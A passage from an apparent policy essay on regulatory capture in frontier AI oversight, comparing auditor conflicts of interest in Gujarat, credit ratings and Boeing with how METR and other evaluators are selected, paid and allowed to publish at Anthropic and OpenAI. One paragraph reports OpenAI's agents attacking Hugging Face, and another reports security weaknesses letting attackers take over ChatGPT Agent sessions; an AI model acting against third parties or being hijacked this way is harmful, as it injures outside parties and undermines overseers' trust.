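A court deciding whether an AI developer took reasonable care could make the same mistake by asking whether the developer had a safety framework like everyone else's, instead of whether the framework would have prevented the accident. However, Edelman's study measured how much judges deferred to procedures, not how much discrimination the procedures failed to stop, so some of them may have worked.

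For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics inside technology companies and had little formal authority over products. These employees could win changes by citing regulation or product quality, but had trouble getting other concerns addressed. A standard could therefore strengthen their position if it required a particular result, but would give them little to bargain with if it required only paperwork.

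### Do only developers know enough?

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that standards need technical and industrial expertise, and that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know them best. The Commission is partly right, because someone who has never tested a frontier model can easily write a test that is impossible to run or too easy to pass.

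Suppose a standard requires developers to measure whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, and the model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts. A test that allows one attempt will usually miss this. If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A technical detail such as the number of attempts could therefore determine whether the model passes. A developer's engineers are well placed to notice this, and their employer may prefer a test with fewer attempts.

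Expertise also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. An engineer can estimate that a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, but has no special authority to decide whether the public should accept that rate. When the same committee estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable, it can present a choice about other people's safety as a matter of engineering.

People outside the developers also have the relevant knowledge. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of JTC 21's draft standards for the Act and found several problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. Companies can also share their knowledge without drafting the rules, as they did for the EU Code, where providers gave evidence and independent experts wrote the text. The Commission's argument against conflict-of-interest rules does not apply to disclosure, because a Microsoft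 engineer can explain a test just as well when the public knows who employs her.

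## Who chooses and pays the safety auditors?

A standard does little good unless someone checks that companies follow it. The company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, and an auditor who reports problems risks losing the client.

Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from a developer, expects to keep the contract for five more years, and finds a serious fault in a model. If reporting the fault brings a 60 per cent chance of losing the contract, an honest report costs the firm $3 million on average. If the firm leaves the fault out, there is a 2 per cent chance that someone finds out and the firm loses its $50 million business, an average cost of only $1 million. A firm that cares only about money will stay silent. It would report the fault if the developer could not replace its auditor, or if regular re-checks raised the chance of discovery to 20 per cent and the average cost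 of silence to $10 million.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 factories. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid at half of the factories and compared them with the other half.

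Since 1996 the most polluting plants had needed a yearly audit, which went to the state's pollution control board. Each plant hired its own auditor. The board recertified auditors every two years, could strike off those who filed false reports, and let no firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

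The experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

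Duflo and colleagues also had a sample of the ordinary audits re-checked, without using the results to pay or punish anyone. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the legal limit, but the researchers found that 59 per cent did. Many auditors seem to have invented readings slightly below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

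| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75 to 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had, so better auditors did not cause the improvement.

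About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the comparison plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the board's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution, but probably only because a regulator was ready to punish the worst offenders.

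The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforced one another. With re-checks alone, plants would still have looked for lenient auditors, and random assignment alone would not have helped if the fee did not cover the work. The pollution board adopted random assignment in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists the board's help in designing the study among the reasons officials used the findings.

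### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Since the early 1970s the main American agencies have charged the bond's issuer instead of investors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage-backed bonds could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one that offered the best rating. According to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

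Poor models and falling house prices would have caused many of these mistakes even if investors had paid for the ratings. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest the conflict of interest also played a part. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex bonds more accurately than the team that rated them for clients. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

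The main failure was letting issuers choose their rating agency, because they could shop for a favorable rating. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, persuaded the agencies to require payment upfront, so that they would earn something even if the bank disliked their rating. Two years later the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to new bonds of this kind, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, created an office to inspect the agencies but only ordered a study of assignment. Regulators never introduced assignment, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

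### Boeing's delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check on its behalf whether designs meet its rules. Since 2009, Boeing has selected and managed its own such employees itself, under FAA supervision.

A fault in a single sensor could cause MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not know this when they reviewed the aircraft. An international panel reported in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough, and saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a congressional committee later obtained, 39 per cent of respondents in this role had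 perceived such pressure.

These reviewers depended on Boeing for their careers, and the FAA depended on Boeing for information. Paying the reviewers from a central fund would have helped with the first problem but not the second. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A law that Congress had passed a month earlier still lets the FAA delegate this work to employees whom manufacturers choose, but the FAA must approve those employees, managers may not interfere with them, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems.

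### What AI evaluators can see

The best-known outside evaluator of frontier models is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It usually needs a developer's cooperation. Of the 22 risk assessments listed in METR's *Featured Research*, 19 were done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their models' weights. Anyone can re-check a test on such a model, as the engineering colleges re-checked smokestacks in Gujarat, but the developer of a closed model can refuse to allow it.

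METR's access was limited at first. Its team, then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined GPT-4 in 2023 and concluded that it could not reliably judge the model's dangers without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests of unreleased models as informal pilots.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who should learn much more. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

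Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, which is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact parts of their reports. METR is in the third tier, with access like an employee's and publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

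Working inside a company could also make an evaluator more sympathetic to it. Duflo and colleagues discuss earlier research suggesting that auditors psychologically cannot stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. The auditors in their own study became much more honest when the incentives changed, so the problem can be reduced. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while METR's staff have desks at Anthropic.

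### What they can publish

The two companies were reluctant to give up control over what evaluators publish. Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

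Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. By the time Anthropic announced METR's access, it had given up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

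A developer can influence a report without having a veto over it. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected their decisions about what to write and redact.

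The same fear could affect any evaluator that relies on invitations, including one like METR, which has no fee at stake but could lose its access. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its staff acknowledged trying not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. They stood by their conclusions but wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose. A reader commented below the report that, according to a footnote, companies could have left the process silently at any time.

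### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. Its largest publicly announced source of donations is the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropists together to fund large projects and backed both METR's and RAND's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR free model access and tokens, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. These are valuable because running a frontier model for long periods can be expensive.

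METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, wrote in an earlier forum post that it would accept money from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as this was less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It also promises to disclose in its company assessments any conflict of interest it cannot remove. METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators, like developers, therefore help write the rules for their own work.

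Anthropic has a more conventional arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but would prefer the state or a pooled fund to pay in the long run. METR, by contrast, was to use its own money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) confirms that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. The announcement gives no fee, although The American Conservative described the investment as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion.

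The fee may matter less than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Research Live's *Accenture and Anthropic expand partnership to grow businesses’ AI adoption* describes a separate deal to train about 30,000 Accenture staff, including engineers who will help clients use Claude. Accenture therefore has a reason to want Claude to look safe, even if somebody else pays for the evaluation. American financial audit rules generally bar an accounting firm from direct business relationships with a company it audits, apart from professional services and ordinary purchases. No comparable federal rule covers AI evaluators.

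Accenture also has a reputation to protect and many other sources of income. It reported revenue of about $70 billion for its 2025 financial year, so $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of that. Losing one evaluation contract would hurt the company much less than it would hurt a small evaluator with a single client.

### Shared funders and personal ties

Critics say the evaluators are too close to the companies even when the companies don't pay them. The American Conservative points out that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The article also says that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR.

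When Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. He joined Anthropic in 2025, after leaving Open Philanthropy. The claim that Open Philanthropy funds METR directly is unconfirmed. It did make grants to ARC, METR's former parent, and gave Redwood Research more than $20 million between 2021 and 2023. The charge of shared funding is therefore better supported for Redwood than for METR. Open Philanthropy's main funders had also invested in Anthropic.

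The critics could have cited a more direct tie. In 2023 Anthropic named Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, as one of the first members of the trust that helps choose the company's board. METR was part of ARC until it became independent that December. Christiano left the trust in 2024 to work for the US AI Safety Institute. Barnes had worked at OpenAI before she started the team that became METR.

These ties are a good reason to ask for disclosure, but they do not show that anyone softened a finding. METR says it takes no payment, limits who can donate and discloses remaining conflicts. Its published work is a better test of bias. If ties to Anthropic biased METR, it should be gentler with Anthropic than with other developers. The investigation of OpenAI's agents can't rule that out, because OpenAI is Anthropic's rival.

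A report on Anthropic from 5 November is more useful. METR's researchers studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself had caused much of the change. The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

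Anthropic also redacted much of that report, which limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to speed up. Both reasons may be sincere, but an outsider can't tell how much each influenced a particular redaction.

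METR has handled some disagreements more openly. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore compare the two, which is seldom possible with a financial audit. METR also said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

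### Audit duties in law

The laws and agreements mostly leave the choice of auditor to the company. The FRONTIER Act would limit the largest developers to licensed verification organisations, and California's AB 1405 will eventually limit companies to enrolled auditors. Under either, a company could still pick the one it preferred. The White House Accord does not specify how its outside reviews should work. It is unconfirmed whether Illinois's SB 315 requires audits.

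Licences and enrolment can keep out incompetent auditors. Gujarat had both, but auditors there still filed false reports because plants could choose among certified firms. A state that relies on a list of approved auditors would need a way to catch dishonest ones and would have to remove them often enough to deter the rest.

Doug Fiefia, the Utah representative whose AI bill failed in 2026, said in December that his colleagues were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, replied that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure.

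Schruers has identified a real difference from Gujarat, where the law set a limit for each pollutant and two people with the same equipment could compare readings. Evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so a bonus for matching a second evaluator's answer could reward conformity instead of accuracy. Random assignment would also be harder because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and some of them work for several developers, whereas Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms. A pooled fund would be easier to copy, since it needs neither a numerical limit nor many auditors.

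More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter in which evaluators ask for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. These conditions would make it easier to publish unfavorable results, but a developer could still choose the evaluator it expected to find the fewest problems.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Publication |
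|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Three visits a year | Report goes to the regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed | Researchers, at random | Central fund, with a bonus for accuracy | Three visits a year, plus re-checks | Report goes to the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Like an employee's, with exceptions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
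| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not disclosed | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for now | Planned to be like an employee's; more limited at first | Anthropic may approve reports by new evaluators |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | METR takes no payment; others not disclosed | Full access promised but not yet given | Evaluators control findings; OpenAI redacts confidential information |
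| White House Accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act, top tier (not enacted) | The developer, from licensed organisations | Probably the developer | Enough to judge risk continuously; details unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

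## Do staff moves and reliance on industry expertise change regulators' decisions?

The government official who decides how to respond to an auditor's report may have worked for the audited company, or may hope to. Critics of the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate, fear that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Some economists argue instead that officials enforce the rules strictly, because doing so demonstrates skills that employers will pay for.

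A large gap in pay could make an official stricter or more lenient, depending on what the company wants from a former official. Suppose an official who earns $150,000 has a 10 per cent chance of a $500,000 job at an AI developer. If finding a dangerous fault in the developer's model impresses the company and raises that chance to 15 per cent, finding it is worth an average of $17,500 a year to the official. If it annoys the company and lowers the chance to 5 per cent, the official loses the same amount.

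### Patent examiners

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them. Many examiners leave for law firms that file applications for inventors. These firms can pay new lawyers as much as $160,000, while an examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not simply pick easy ones from firms they liked.

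Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The gap remained when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared decisions by the same examiner and allowed for each firm's usual success rate. An examiner might still have joined a firm because its applications were impressive, so they looked for signs that examiners were thinking about future jobs:

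- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, granting them 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near the university where they had studied, which is where they tended to look for work. Examiners who stayed at the office did not.

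Later patents cited the favoured patents 21 to 27 per cent less often, a common sign of lower quality. None of this shows an explicit bargain, since habitual courtesy towards possible employers would produce the same figures.

### Securities lawyers and bank regulators

A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, found nearly the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014 draft) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting. About 31 per cent of the lawyers left for private law firms. In cases that involved damages, these lawyers had won more in damages than their colleagues. They were no less likely to refer a case for criminal prosecution or to charge a chief executive.

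Lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher still. An increase in a firm's specialisation from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent increase in the likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. On some measures, though, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

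The study covers only what happened after the SEC filed charges. An SEC lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so less visibly by never bringing the case, and the SEC does not release data on people it investigated but did not charge. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar point in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before cases reached litigation. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

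Data on bank regulators provide weaker evidence against favouritism. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. Slightly more officials left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if officials traded leniency for jobs. Lucca and colleagues think people join regulators to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. If so, officials would gain from making the rules more complicated than necessary.

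Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve". It compares staff movements with enforcement across states and years, so it cannot show whether an official spared a particular bank. It also relies on CVs posted online, and people who post them may be unusually interested in changing jobs.

These findings are compatible because the employers wanted different things. A law firm that files patent applications benefits from a generous examiner. A firm that defends clients against the SEC needs lawyers who know how to build a tough case, and its clients need the firm more when they fear the SEC. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise argues that the merits of the revolving door vary between agencies.

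In AI, the effect may therefore vary between jobs in the same agency. A government tester who breaks a model's safeguards shows a skill that developers' security teams want. An official who decides whether to delay a release, or how high to set a compute threshold, has fewer chances to show technical skill and more chances to antagonise a future employer, so favouritism is more likely in those decisions than in the tests.

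### Moves between AI companies and governments

People have moved in both directions since governments began to oversee frontier AI.

| Person | From | To | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | White House national security staff | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Co-leader of the study that informed California's SB 53 | Anthropic | 2026 |
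| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center; earlier OpenAI | US AI Safety Institute | 2024 |
| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI, which supplies training data | White House science office | 2025 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Body that became the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 2023 |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft | 2025 |
| Cédric O | French digital minister until 2022 | Adviser to and shareholder in Mistral | 2023 |
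| Aura Salla | Meta's EU lobbying office; earlier the European Commission | European Parliament | 2024 |

The European examples are politicians because moves by the EU AI Office's own staff are harder to document. Beaty's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* is a public list kept since August 2026 by the Revolving Door Project, a US campaign group. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, published by the same group, Dardari (2026) argues that companies use such hires to get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. No study has measured whether any of these moves changed a decision about AI.

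Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board in January 2026 and left it that summer to become an executive at the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. The 2025 study he co-led for Governor Newsom favoured transparency rules that Anthropic later endorsed, but it also described benefits of outside assessment, which could have cost the company more. Showing favouritism would require evidence that the prospect of a job at Anthropic affected the study's recommendations.

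The British moves in the table raise a different concern, which is that people who come from a developer, as Leung did, may remain loyal to former colleagues. deHaan and colleagues looked for this at the SEC in a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, and found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest.

Most cooling-off rules restrict lobbying by senior people. Senior American officials generally may not contact their former department on someone else's behalf for a year. A stricter rule bars senior bank examiners for a year from taking pay from a bank they supervised. Britain barred Sunak from lobbying the government for two years after he left office. The EU normally imposes a one-year lobbying ban on senior officials and requires all former staff to report new jobs for two years.

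Even under a lobbying ban, a former official can explain to a new employer how the agency makes decisions. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement director, could not appear before the SEC for his new law firm's clients for a year but could advise his colleagues behind the scenes. A junior tester can usually join an AI developer without a long wait.

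### Capture without a job offer

Companies may also influence officials who don't want to work for them. In a 2010 article the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which companies gain control over a rule by supplying more information than others can process. American agencies must consider every comment on a proposed rule or risk losing in court, and commenters have little reason to be brief. If a company submits thousands of technical pages, a small public-interest group may give up, and officials may hear only from those who can pay staff to read them.

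Companies can also contact an agency before the public sees a draft rule. In a 2011 study of 90 American air-pollution rules, Wagner and two co-authors found that industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency at this stage as public-interest groups did. An agency that has heard mostly from industry may propose a rule that already reflects industry's concerns.

In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's 2013 book, the law professor James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which officials may adopt an industry's worldview while sincerely trying to serve the public. He thought this was more likely when officials saw people in the industry as members of their own group, as having higher status or as part of their social circle. All three would apply to an AI official who trained alongside a developer's engineers, admires their work and sees them at weekends.

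An essay in ProMarket suggests that SEC lawyers could come to distrust private lawsuits by shareholders without receiving any favour. They deal constantly with defence lawyers, who tend to distrust these suits, but rarely meet the lawyers who bring them. The theory is difficult to test, because an official who agrees with a company may have been influenced by friends there or persuaded by a good argument.

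### Public comments on AI rules

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one part of Wagner's theory. They collected comments on 40 federal consultations about AI and removed duplicates and attachments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, after checking the method against hand-labelled comments.

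Businesses cited less evidence in their comments than other organisations did. The model predicts about four citations in a business comment of average length. At the same length, universities included 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference. Over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 commenters, about 5 per cent of the total, made 55 per cent of the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

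These results count against the idea that AI companies overwhelm officials with more references than anyone else. They are weaker evidence about total volume, because comparing comments of equal length removes any advantage a company gains by writing longer ones, and businesses were the largest group of commenters. Companies can also supply information without citing anything. An official may learn more from a developer's unpublished test results than from ten journal articles, but nobody outside the company can check those results.

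The study also leaves out private meetings and does not measure whether comments changed any rule. Many of the consultations have not led to regulation, so those had no outcome to measure.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments with changes to more than 30 American rules between 1994 and 2001. Final rules moved towards what businesses had asked for, but not towards other commenters' requests. Businesses also had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

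Businesses might have done better because they asked for small technical corrections that agencies could easily accept. Most of the rules were also routine and attracted little attention, so the result may not apply to a prominent AI law. Tran and colleagues cite a later study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a company's comment mainly to protect a rule in court.

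### Who pays for AI research

A university's comment may itself depend on industry money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science departments at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The sample was small and excluded professors who did not disclose their funding, so the finding can't be reliably generalized to the whole field.

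Companies also fund safety research directly. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists created a fund of more than $10 million for it. In 2025 the UK AISI launched a £15 million fund for research on controlling AI, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. The AISI therefore tests the models of a company that helps support its research programme. The grants may produce useful work that nobody else would have paid for.

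Medicine provides better evidence on whether funding affects conclusions. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. No comparable estimate exists for AI safety research. AI companies might influence that research more by choosing which questions to fund and which models researchers can examine than by affecting its conclusions directly.

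Some industry research also reaches officials before peer review. In Tran and colleagues' sample, 64 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, papers that have not been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities. Preprints are normal in AI, and across all commenters about 44 per cent of the distinct preprints cited later appeared in peer-reviewed outlets. But an official without technical training may not be able to tell which of the remaining preprints are sound.

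### Hiring people who understand the models

A regulator that refused to hire from industry to avoid its influence would exclude many of the people with relevant expertise. Few people have trained or tested a frontier model without working for a developer. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates in the United States took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

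Experienced staff can find faults that companies miss. In 2025 CAISI found two security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

Governments pay such people much less than developers do. The figures below are approximate, and the company salaries exclude shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

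| Organisation | Staff | Pay for technical work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, not all technical | From roughly €50,000 for contract specialists |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 |
| CAISI | Current number unconfirmed | Most federal salaries capped just below $200,000 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Thousands each | Often above $300,000 for research posts |

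The gap makes good staff hard to keep as well as to recruit. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators stayed a median of six years, and that those with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree left about two years earlier than others. About 88 per cent of those who joined in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined two decades later. Tabakovic and Wollmann found evidence of favouritism, but they warn that limiting the jobs staff can take after leaving could discourage talented people from joining the patent office.

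Suppose a reviewer with industry experience notices 80 per cent of the serious faults in a model but plays down one in ten of those, out of sympathy or ambition. The agency then learns of 72 per cent of the faults. A second reviewer, without that experience, notices only 40 per cent but reports them all. The agency would do better with the second reviewer only if the first hid more than half of the faults they noticed. The comparison changes if the first reviewer plays down the most dangerous faults, which they might do because those would also cost a future employer the most.

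## Can regulation be designed to resist capture?

If an agency is likely to end up protecting the companies it regulates, a government could refuse to create it, create it with safeguards, or run the activity itself. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman described how three free-market economists, including himself, had each chosen a different answer for industries that tend towards monopoly, such as railways. Henry Simons disliked American regulation so much that he preferred public ownership. Walter Eucken, who had watched the German state run its railways, preferred regulation. Friedman reluctantly chose to leave a private monopoly alone, provided the results were tolerable.

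All three answers have supporters in AI policy. Dickinson would leave most harms to the courts and general law. Amodei would let government agencies block models, with embedded evaluators to check what developers tell them. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that the US government should build its own AI systems so that it does not depend on a few companies. The choice among them depends mainly on Friedman's proviso, because people who expect a catastrophe from unregulated AI will not find the results tolerable, however badly an agency might behave.

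### Paying an agency to tell the truth

The standard economic model of this problem, from Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), has a monopoly firm, an agency that investigates it, and a Congress that sets the terms on which the firm operates. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress does not. The agency sometimes finds proof. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and say its search failed.

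If Congress has no proof, it must offer terms that even a high-cost firm could accept, and a low-cost firm can then keep the difference as extra profit. That profit is the firm's stake in the agency's silence. The firm can return the favour with a future job, entertainment or an easy life free of public criticism. Such favours are inefficient. They may be illegal, and an official would usually rather have the cash, so a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm more than $1. Laffont and Tirole call the excess the transfer cost. To keep the agency honest, Congress must reward it for producing proof of low costs, on top of its normal income, by at least

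stake ÷ (1 + transfer cost)

Suppose the firm's stake in the agency's silence is $100 million and the transfer cost is 1, so that every dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm two. The firm can offer favours worth at most $50 million to the agency, so Congress must offer a reward of $50 million for proof that the firm has low costs. If the firm has low costs half the time, and the agency can prove it in 40 per cent of those cases, Congress pays the reward one time in five, or $10 million on average.

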